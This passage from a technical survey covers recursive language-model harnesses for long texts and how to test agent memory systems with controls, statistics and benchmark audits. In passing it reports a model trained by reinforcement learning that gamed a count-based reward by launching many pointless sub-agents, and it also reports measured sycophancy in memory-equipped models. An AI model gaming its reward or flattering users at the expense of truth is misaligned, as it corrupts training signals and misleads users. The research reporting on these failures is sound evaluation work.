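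A slice can also fail completely, for example if the model's output is in a format that the code can't read. If each slice had a 2 per cent chance of failing this way, a third of runs would lose at least one slice, and each lost slice would lower the total by about 5 per cent without warning. The code should check that every slice returned 1,000 labels and rerun any that did not.

### Results with GPT-5

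Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the loop. The table gives the score and, where they reported it, the average cost per question. The pair task is the quadratic variant of OOLONG, and the last column shows results on BrowseComp-Plus with 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens.

| | OOLONG | Pairs | 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
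| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0 (text too long) |
| Compaction agent | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 70.5 ($0.57) |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 52.0 | 4.8 | 94.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 88.0 ($0.44) |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 92.0 ($0.55) |
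| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) | 92.0 ($0.51) |

Recursion added little on the 1,000 documents. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent given the text as a file, scored 94.0, and the recursive model without its recursive calls scored 88.0. Most of the gain over compaction therefore came from moving the text out of the context window and letting the model search it with code.

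One run on this task shows how little text the model may need to read. The question asked who won a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew, and the documents came to 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 wrote a keyword search for "festival", "beauty pageant" and some dishes it guessed might fit. It sent one promising match to a smaller model, which found the winner's name, and GPT-5 then made two more calls to check the answer. The run cost eight cents. Reading all the documents for a question would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75, even with GPT-5-mini. But the method relies on guessing words that appear in the right document, so it shares grep's weakness.

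On OOLONG, calling a model does seem to matter. Without such calls, the main model fell back on keyword rules to label the items and did worse than GPT-5 reading the text directly. With one level of calls (depth 1), it scored twelve points higher than GPT-5 alone. With only 50 questions, a gap of that size could still be due to chance.

The pair task gives the clearest case for recursion. Its answers list every pair of users who meet some condition, often thousands of pairs, so GPT-5 alone probably failed partly because it couldn't write them all out. Code can write out lists that long, which may be why even depth 0 reached 43.9. Accuracy rose at every further depth. With only 20 questions, the differences between successive depths are uncertain, but the gap between 0.1 and 76 is not. OpenCode could also have written code for this task but scored only 4.8, which suggests that an agent may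 need to be told to work this way.

### Ordinary coding agents with text in files

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, tested the simpler design more widely. They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, the path to a file or folder with no special instructions on how to read it, and tested it on 200 questions from each benchmark. Oolong-synth is the full set of counting tasks; Zhang and colleagues used one part of it. Oolong-real uses the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts.

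| Score (cost per question) | Oolong-synth, 536K tokens | Oolong-real, 385K tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 100,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading directly | 59.2 ($1.42) | 22.5 ($0.77) | 20.0 ($0.28) |
| Retrieval of the top ten passages | 45.5 ($0.05) | 13.4 ($0.03) | 65.0 ($0.11) |
| Recursive model | 64.4 ($0.92) | 23.1 ($0.09) | – |
| Codex with files | 71.8 ($0.19) | 33.7 ($0.42) | 88.5 ($0.70) |

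GPT-5 read texts of more than 200,000 tokens in overlapping windows and then combined the answers from each window. On BrowseComp-Plus, it was given only a random sample of 100,000 tokens, so its score of 20 per cent probably reflects answers learned in training. Cao and colleagues left the recursive model out of the BrowseComp-Plus comparison because running it over all 100,000 documents would have taken too long.

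To find which user had the most "contradiction" pairs among 1,772 unlabelled sentence pairs, Codex wrote rules that looked for words such as "not" and "never" instead of calling a model on each slice. It then read the results, added rules for mismatched quantities and ran the script again, which gave the right answer. Rules like these mislabel many items but can still identify the top user. The errors matter more when a question asks for an exact number, because OOLONG gives only 0.42 points to an answer that is off by three.

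This partly conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that keyword rules do worse than model calls on OOLONG. Some of the difference probably comes from the data, since Cao and colleagues used a mixture of data sets. Zhang and colleagues used only general-knowledge questions that the model had to sort by type of answer, such as a person or a place, and simple rules are bad at that. Codex also revises its scripts many times. Its lead over the recursive model on Oolong-synth is small enough to be due to chance.

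How the harness presents the text can matter too. Codex answered 89 of 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with one file per document, against 83 when all the documents were in a single file. With separate files, it searched less often and read selected line ranges more often. The gap could be chance, but using separate files takes no extra work. Adding a search tool didn't help. On the 200 questions, Codex scored 88.5 with only its own commands, 84.0 when embedding search was added and 78.5 when BM25 was added instead. With either tool, it ran far fewer searches of its own, and Cao and colleagues suspect that it came to rely on imperfect rankings. A builder who offers an agent both keyword and embedding search should check that the second tool raises accuracy.

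An agent can treat its own history the same way. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a coding agent a log of its past actions in a game, which the agent can search, for instance to find every move that changed the score. *Realize What Matters* (2026) first turns the relevant documents into structured data, then has the model write code over the result. This suits a collection that gets many questions. In the message-log example, the labels for 20,000 messages could be saved to a file, and the next question about late deliveries could be answered without rereading the messages.

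### A reproduction with other models

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) ran Zhang and colleagues' software with the open-weight models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Each score comes from a single run of 20 questions. One task was to find a number hidden in unrelated text, and the other was OOLONG with fairly short inputs of 1,000 to 65,000 tokens.

| Accuracy (%) | Hidden number, DeepSeek | Hidden number, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
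|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 85 | 90 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 70 | 90 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Wang found that DeepSeek scored 0 without recursion because it wrote the answers it had worked out as long explanations, while the scoring software accepted only a strict format. Its rise to 42.1 with recursion is therefore not strong support for the recursive design. Kimi's results are a better guide, and there the recursive design lost 27 points on texts that the model could read directly.

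Deeper recursion mostly added time. DeepSeek alone took 3.6 seconds to find a hidden number, compared with 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. In one run at depth 2, it spent twelve minutes rechecking labels it had already assigned. In another, it was asked for the "magic numbers" in a text but ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Kimi often returned a line of code that would print the answer instead of the answer. Some failures occurred because the software couldn't parse Kimi's reasoning until Wang changed the code. The drops on OOLONG from depth 1 to depth 2 amount to one or two of 20 answers each, so they may be chance. The fall from 100 to 70 per cent on the simplest task is less likely to be chance.

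In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the open-weight Qwen3-Coder also did worse at greater depth, scoring 48.0 on OOLONG at depth 1 and 26.0 at depth 2. Its code often contained syntax errors, and at greater depth the models it called made them too. It also tended to overuse calls, in one case sending each line of the log to a model separately. In one run on the pair task, it had a complete list of pairs in a variable after the first step, but it rebuilt the list five times and then gave a different, wrong answer. That run cost $1.12. GPT-5 did not have these problems, so the effect of depth seems to depend on how well the model writes code and relies on the results.

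### Training models to delegate

These models had received no training in this way of working. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to teach it. Each agent in the tree of calls gets its own reward:

R = s + λ × (average s of the agents it called)

Here s is the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much credit it gets for the average success of its sub-agents. With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task and has three of its four sub-agents succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. Using the average matters because when Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful sub-agents instead, the model learned to launch many easy and pointless ones, and its success rate fell.

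On Oolong-real, a trained recursive model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.320, against 0.203 for the same model trained as a single agent, but it took 175 seconds per question against 13. The comparison somewhat favours recursion, because the single agent couldn't read any of the texts within its 32,000-token training window and learned to rely on pattern matching. Nearly all the successful recursive runs went only one level deep, which makes sense because counting needs only one round of slicing. In a crafting game where each item requires other items, successful runs went much deeper.

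Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that training on short tasks should carry over to long ones in this design, because the main model writes nearly the same loop for either and each call sees a slice of familiar size. In their tests it did so for texts 2 to 64 times longer. They also trained Qwen3.8-27B on synthetic examples to produce RLM-27B, and compared the versions on eight benchmarks of long texts:

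| Average over eight benchmarks | Score | Turns by the main model | Runs that called a model (%) | Runs that hit the 40-turn limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B reading directly | 30.5 | – | – | – |
| Recursive, untrained | 46.1 | 18.4 | 43 | 33 |
| Recursive, trained on short tasks | 48.5 | 16.9 | 42 | 25 |
| RLM-27B | 58.5 | 6.5 | 97 | 1 |

Training on short tasks from other benchmarks added only 2.4 points. RLM-27B gained more, but Claude Opus 5.5 designed RLM-27B's synthetic training examples after seeing separate samples of the same eight benchmarks, so part of the gain may not carry over to new kinds of tasks.

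They also tested recursion directly, on chains of four tasks in which each answer unlocks the next. RLM-27B completed 55.2 per cent of the chains. A hint that the model should pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2 per cent, while training it to do so raised it to 77.5 per cent. Instructions alone may therefore be a poor way to get a model to recurse more deeply. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) adds that splitting a task, solving the parts and judging the results each need their own training signal.

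*No More Free Lunch* (2026), by contrast, describes models with long windows as uniquely suited to tasks where the amount of work grows quickly with the size of the collection, and notes that researchers mostly developed search-based agents on easier tasks. Results on the paper's own benchmark, CTC-Bench, don't fully support this. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.9 on parts of it when reading directly and 19.1 as an untrained recursive model, while RLM-27B scored 39.8. Qwen3.8-27B is far from the strongest model of late 2026, though, and a model with a million-token window might do much better reading directly.

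### Where the design breaks

Slicing can separate facts that belong together. Splitting at line breaks easily avoids cutting a message in half. Overlapping the slices also helps, but with an overlap of 2,000 tokens between twenty slices, 760 messages would appear twice, so the code has to remove duplicates by message number. Related messages that are far apart are harder to handle. If a customer reports a late parcel in the third slice and withdraws the complaint in the seventeenth, no single call receives both. The calls can return order numbers along with labels for the code to match up, but only if the main model anticipates the problem.

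The delay depends on whether the calls can run at the same time. Zhang and colleagues' first version ran them one after another, so if each of the twenty calls in the log example took 30 seconds, the loop would take ten minutes. In parallel, they would take about 30 seconds. In Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game, 84 per cent of calls ran in parallel, and the recursive agent finished hard tasks 2.5 times faster than the single agent. In web research, where each search depends on the last, under 2 per cent of calls ran in parallel, and the recursive agent was 18 times slower than the single agent.

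A few very expensive runs also make the average cost misleading. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the average was $1.10 per question, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Zhang and colleagues found that the median recursive run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, and that runs in which the model struggled to find an answer pushed up the average. A harness should therefore limit the calls, running time and spending for each question, and stop any run that exceeds a limit.

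A builder can start by giving a coding agent the text as files, which needs no new software. If the agent does badly on questions that need every entry, the next step is to let its code call a model, at depth 1. Claude Code and Codex have added ways for code to launch sub-agents, so this may need little more than a change of instructions. Greater depth is worth testing only with a model that writes reliable code, and on tasks whose parts are too large for one call.

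## Testing a memory system and locating its faults

When an agent with a memory system gives a wrong answer, the system may have failed to store the fact, its search may have missed it, or the model may have read it and still got the answer wrong. Each fault needs a different repair, and an overall accuracy score doesn't distinguish them. A builder can tell them apart by repeating the same questions and changing only what the model reads.

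### The control conditions

The test needs at least a hundred questions of the kinds users will ask, each with a known answer and a list of the records that support it. The questions are worth checking first. *Ground Truth First* (2026) gave a model the whole collection as input, tested it on all 220 generated questions, and dropped the five it got wrong. The builder then runs the memory system and five controls, using the same questions, answering model and judge model for all six.

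1. With no memory, the model gets only the question. A high score means that the questions don't test memory.
2. With random chunks, it gets as much stored text as a search would return, picked at random. This shows whether having some text about the user helps in itself.
3. With plain retrieval, it gets the top k chunks of the original text. A more elaborate system has to beat this to justify its cost.
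4. With full context, it gets the whole history, if that fits.
5. With gold evidence, it gets only the records that support the answer.

Errors on the gold evidence come from the answering model, the judge or the answer key, and no change to the memory system will fix them. The gap between the gold evidence and the memory system is what the system loses in writing and searching together. To split that gap, Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, add a condition in which the model reads everything in the store:

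loss in writing = score with gold evidence − score with the whole store

loss in search = score with the whole store − score with the retrieved part

They tested this on LongMemEval with stores of only 5,000 tokens, about 4 per cent of each history. The model scored 53 per cent when given the gold evidence. With a store that kept only the latest raw chunks, it scored 22 when it read the whole store and 18 when it read the retrieved part. Writing therefore lost 31 points, because the store had discarded everything but the end of the conversation, and search lost 4. In a better method, a model guessed five likely future questions about each session and stored the passages that answered them. This lost 4 points in writing and 7 in search. The 4 points lost in writing are an upper limit on the loss from missing information, because a model may also find terse notes harder to use than the original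 messages.

A large store won't fit in the context window, so the builder has to search it for each needed fact, using the answer as well as the question. In *EvalMem* (2026), a thorough search found 95.6 per cent of the facts in the stores, while a weaker one found 70.2 per cent. A builder relying on the weaker search would have blamed the write path for failing to save many facts that the system had stored.

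| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| No memory scores well | The questions don't need the history | Drop the questions it gets right |
| Gold evidence scores badly | Answering model, judge or answer key | Read the failures, then try a stronger model |
| Full context scores far below gold evidence | Context rot or refusals | Halve the history and count the refusals |
| Plain retrieval beats the memory system | Writing or the system's own search | Give the model the whole store |
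| Whole store scores far below gold evidence | Writing | Search the store for the missing facts |
| Whole store does well, the system badly | Search | Raise k, change the embedding model, add keyword search |
| The right record arrives but the answer is wrong | Use | Remove competing records, add dates and sources |
| Direct questions work, indirect ones fail | The question doesn't resemble the record | Place the fact in the input, as InMind does |

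MemDerive's questions about intermediate steps extend this method to answers that no single record contains. CompAct-Bench applies the equivalent test to compaction by resuming a run from its summary.

Published tests disagree about which fault is most common, partly because they limit the store differently. Across seven systems on LoCoMo, *EvalMem* attributes wrong answers to search on 22.1 per cent of questions, to writing on 7.7 per cent and to answering on 6.5 per cent, with some answers counted under more than one fault. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three ways of writing with three ways of searching. Changing the search method moved accuracy by 11 to 28 points, and changing the write method moved it by 8 to 13. The paper's summary gives 3 to 8 points for writing, but its own scores show more. It also counts facts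 dropped by the write step as retrieval failures, which inflates the share attributed to search. Writing is the first place to look for a fault when the store is much smaller than the history, and search is the first place to look when the store keeps the original text.

### Changing one component at a time

*MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) applied most of these controls to the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S, the version of the benchmark with histories of about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and graded the answers. Plain retrieval returned ten chunks of about 512 tokens for each question.

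| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 2.2 |
| Random chunks | 3.2 |
| Plain retrieval, MiniLM embeddings | 47.2 |
| Full context | 49.8 |
| Plain retrieval, OpenAI embeddings | 53.4 |

The first two rows show that the questions need the history. The two retrieval rows differ only in the embedding model, and changing it added 6.2 points, as much as many papers claim for a new memory design. On a question about the length of a user's commute, the MiniLM version retrieved a passage mentioning an hour each way, while the OpenAI version found the correct 45 minutes. The score rose by about 11 points on questions that needed several sessions but fell by 10 points on the 30 questions about preferences.

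Plain retrieval and full context were about level with GPT-4o-mini, but not with the other two models:

| Accuracy (%) | Questions | Plain retrieval | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

On 188 of the 300 full-context questions, Sonnet replied that the information wasn't in the conversation, though it was. Testing only Sonnet would have suggested that retrieval is far better than full context, and testing only Gemini would have suggested the opposite. These models are also fairly old. GPT-5-mini scored 82.4 per cent from the full LongMemEval history in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, so the tie with GPT-4o-mini is probably weak evidence about current models.

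Wang ran Mem0 on only the first 100 questions, because storing each history took about two hours and more than 1,000 model calls. Twelve runs crashed. On the other 88 questions, Mem0 scored 72.7 per cent, plain retrieval with OpenAI embeddings 73.9, and plain retrieval with MiniLM 61.4. If Wang had used only the weaker MiniLM baseline, Mem0 would have appeared to win by 11 points. Storing a history cost at least 50 cents with Mem0 and about one cent with plain retrieval.

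Excluding crashed runs from the accuracy figure favours Mem0. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a fairer method, which reports accuracy on completed runs, accuracy on all runs, and the share of runs completed. For Mem0 these would be 72.7, 64 and 88 per cent. The 88 questions also cover only two of the benchmark's six question types, and omit those about dates and changed facts, where extraction might help most.

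The subset distorts another comparison. Wang reports that a model keeping its own notes scored 42.0 per cent, about five points below plain retrieval, but the notes were tested on only the first 100 questions and retrieval on all 500. The benchmark orders its questions by type, and the first 100 are mostly easy ones about a single session. Judging by its results on each type, retrieval would have scored between 56 and 60 per cent on those 100 questions, which would put the notes roughly 14 to 18 points behind.

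MemDelta has no gold-evidence condition. It therefore can't show how many of the remaining errors came from search and how many from GPT-4o-mini.

### Telling a difference from chance

When two systems answer the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong tell us nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, which Wang used, counts only the disagreements. If b is the number of questions that only the first system got right, and c the number that only the second did, then

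χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time.

The better embedding model answered 31 more of the 500 questions correctly. Wang reports a 0.004 probability of so large a gap arising by chance, but not how many questions each model alone got right. A split of about 70 to 39 would produce that probability, since the test statistic would be 30² / 109, or 8.3. On the 88 questions, Mem0 and plain retrieval were one question apart, and the test found no significant difference. The result is compatible with Mem0 being anywhere from 10.8 points worse to 8.4 points better, so it doesn't show that the two are equal.

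The test also assumes that the questions are independent. *Eywa* (2026) points out that LoCoMo has only ten conversations, and one bad extraction can spoil several answers about the same conversation. A bootstrap over conversations accounts for this by drawing ten conversations at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap between the systems, thousands of times. If the gap often changes sign, the ranking is not secure.

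### When the model has the record and misuses it

Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini had a relevant record but still answered wrongly on only 4 to 8 per cent of questions. These cases make up a larger share of all errors as search improves, and were about a third with raw chunks and the team's best search method.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this stage directly by measuring sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user at the expense of the truth. In one example, a user asks whether the Great Wall is visible from space, and the store contains their remark that they were taught in school that it was. Other tasks test whether the model keeps a preference within its proper scope, avoids letting a memory override evidence, picks the current version of a changed preference, and uses a preference when it should.

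With Qwen3-8B, a small model, answering the questions, 61 to 62 per cent of the errors in Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. When a preference had changed, A-Mem returned both the old and new versions in 98.6 per cent of cases, but the model answered only 24 per cent of those cases correctly, so better search would not have helped.

The choice of cases and the weak model both raise that share. Xiang and colleagues designed the benchmark around memories that can mislead. On four older benchmarks, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval, they found that the model failed despite having the evidence on 5.8 to 13.7 per cent of questions, while the evidence was missing on 47.4 to 66.1 per cent. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced Qwen3-8B, A-Mem's score on changed preferences rose from 24.0 to 73.4. In Ding and Wu's stability–plasticity test, A-Mem with Gemini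 3 Flash handled 91 per cent of real updates.

Instructions were a poor remedy. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the full dialogue, telling it to use memory only when appropriate raised its score by 31.6 points on conflicts between memory and evidence. But the instruction lowered scores by 13 to 21 points where the model should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average in every reported setting.

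### What the standard benchmarks measure and omit

Of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, 1,540 have answers, which involve single facts, combinations of facts, dates or some outside knowledge. The other 446 have no answer in the conversation, so the system should decline to answer them. According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), 444 of these have an empty reference answer, and Mem0's scoring function marks every reply to them wrong. Recent comparisons usually leave out the unanswerable questions, so published LoCoMo scores don't show how often a system invents an answer. LoCoMo also doesn't test whether a system handles facts that change, and its conversations fit easily in a current context window.

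LoCoMo's answer key is unreliable too. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) lists 99 errors in the 1,540 answers, or 6.4 per cent. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. Three human annotators for *LazyMem* (2026) found a similar rate, with 19 errors in 314 questions.

Researchers also disagree about how reliable the judge is. Penfield Labs wrote deliberately wrong answers on the right topic for all 1,540 questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 62.8 per cent of them, though it caught about 89 per cent of specific errors such as a wrong name. For *EverMemOS* (2026), people marked 50 answers from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, and the same judge agreed with them at least 98 per cent of the time. Both results can be right, because Penfield Labs tested vague answers and *EverMemOS* tested ordinary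 ones. A weak search tends to produce vague answers, so the judge is most likely to miss the errors that a builder needs to catch.

LongMemEval has 500 questions, of which 133 are about dates, 133 combine several sessions and 78 are about facts that changed. The rest concern single sessions, including the user's preferences and things the assistant said. Thirty of the 500 have no answer in the history. LongMemEval covers more than LoCoMo, but its dialogues are synthetic. Each history also fits in a modern context window, so Penfield Labs calls the benchmark a test of the context window rather than of memory. *DolphinBench* (2026) notes that users have found arithmetic errors and mislabelled evidence in LongMemEval. Neither LongMemEval nor LoCoMo tests whether an agent acts correctly on what it remembers.

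*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds long texts to an agent piece by piece. It tests finding facts, learning a task from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and forgetting outdated information. In one learning task, the agent reads many labelled examples and then labels new ones. A reviewer objected that this is only learning from a long history, and several found the forgetting task artificial because it relies on numbered synthetic facts. Hu and colleagues replied that natural histories rarely have a clear record of what should be forgotten, and that the task is solvable because o4-mini did very well on a 6,000-token version. The benchmark has only language tasks and does not test tool use.

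### Comparing systems at the same reading budget

A system can also score well simply by giving the model more text. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, propose comparing systems at fixed retrieval budgets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 characters per question. The systems they tested include their own, Theoria, and Hindsight, which combines several kinds of search. They loaded 81 research papers into each system and asked 66 questions, first with default settings and then at each budget. A model scored the answers out of ten.

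| | Score, default settings | Characters per question | Score, 30,000-character budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 8.04 | 2,552,000 | 5.27 |
| Plain retrieval | 7.22 | 21,000 | 7.25 |
| Theoria | 6.82 | 29,000 | 7.19 |
| Hindsight | 6.81 | 19,000 | 6.53 |
| Cognee | 6.20 | 282,000 | 5.28 |
| Mem0 | 5.65 | 6,000 | 6.97 |

Graphiti fell from first to last and Mem0 rose from last to third. Plain retrieval, Theoria and Mem0 were statistically tied at this budget.

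Graphiti's fall under the budgets overstates the weakness of its graph. By default, it returned the original text along with its extracted facts. Sheverev and colleagues had stored each paper as a single record, which was too long for any of the budgets, so they turned off the original text and the budgeted version returned only short facts and entity descriptions. If they had stored the papers in short passages, Graphiti could have returned some of the source text within the budget. The budgets were also approximate, and Graphiti returned about 59,000 characters at the 30,000 setting.

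Sheverev and colleagues also checked the judge against blinded human raters, who chose the same winner in 11 of 22 pairs when the judge's scores differed by less than two points, and in all 29 when they differed by four or more. The researchers advise against ranking systems that are within one or two points of each other, and most of the gaps in the last column are that small. DolphinBench's developers want every result to include cost and response time too, because those are hard to improve by choosing a lenient judge.

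### Disputed vendor scores

Most published scores for commercial memory products come from companies that sell them. In 2025, Chhikara and colleagues at Mem0 reported a LoCoMo score of 66.0 for Zep and about 68 for Mem0's best version. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* argues that Mem0's team set Zep up wrongly by registering both speakers as the same user and adding dates to the message text instead of using Zep's date field. Zep also noted that a model given the full conversation scored higher than every version of Mem0.

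Zep's own figure was also wrong. Zep first claimed 84 per cent, which Mem0's side recalculated as 58.44, according to the software company Atlan. Zep later acknowledged a calculation error and corrected its claim to 75.14. Mem0 also argued that Zep had misconfigured Mem0's product. Later figures are no closer to agreement, and Memori Labs, which sells a rival product, has published a third set.

| LoCoMo score (%), by publisher | Mem0 | Zep | Full context |
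|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 | 68 | 66.0 | 73 |
| Zep, corrected reply | 68 (Mem0's figure) | 75.1 | 73 (Mem0's figure) |
| Memori Labs | 62.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| Mem0, 2026 | 92.5 | 80.3 to 83 | – |
| Zep, 2026 | 91.6 | 94.7 | – |

If Penfield Labs is right about the answer key, a perfect system would score about 93.6. Zep's 94.7 and the 96.1 that Mem0 lists as a claim by another vendor, ZeroMemory, are both higher. Such scores could come from a lenient judge, a corrected answer key, or answers that happen to share the key's errors.

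Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* attributes most of the differences in scores to the set-up, including the answering model, the number of memories retrieved, the prompt and the judge. Mem0 has published its test code so that others can check its results. Hebb Mind, a competitor, says it could not reproduce Mem0's score of 91.6 with that code, though it used a different judge model. Two users had earlier reported similar trouble reproducing Mem0's LoCoMo scores.

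Sometimes a memory system's score doesn't come from the feature it advertises. MemPalace, which organises memories into the wings and rooms of an imaginary building, advertised 96.6 per cent recall on LongMemEval. Sheverev and colleagues report that this score came from ordinary embedding search over the original text, and that turning on the building structure lowered it. The figure also measured how often the system found the right record, which is easier than answering correctly.

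Vendors dispute the harms of memory as well. The AI company Writer reported that memory systems can increase sycophancy up to 25-fold. Zep objects that Writer's prompt told the model to answer only from retrieved memories, and that Mem0's default extraction discards the assistant's messages. MemSyco-Bench found a smaller effect. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave sycophantic answers 19 per cent of the time without memory, 33 per cent with the full dialogue and 32 to 43 per cent with the memory systems. Much of the increase therefore came from giving the model the history, even without a memory system.

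A builder choosing between products should run each one, along with plain retrieval, on the same questions with the same answering model, judge and token budget. Each product should receive messages and dates in the form its documentation describes, since Zep's main complaint about Mem0's test was that Mem0 had not done this for Zep.
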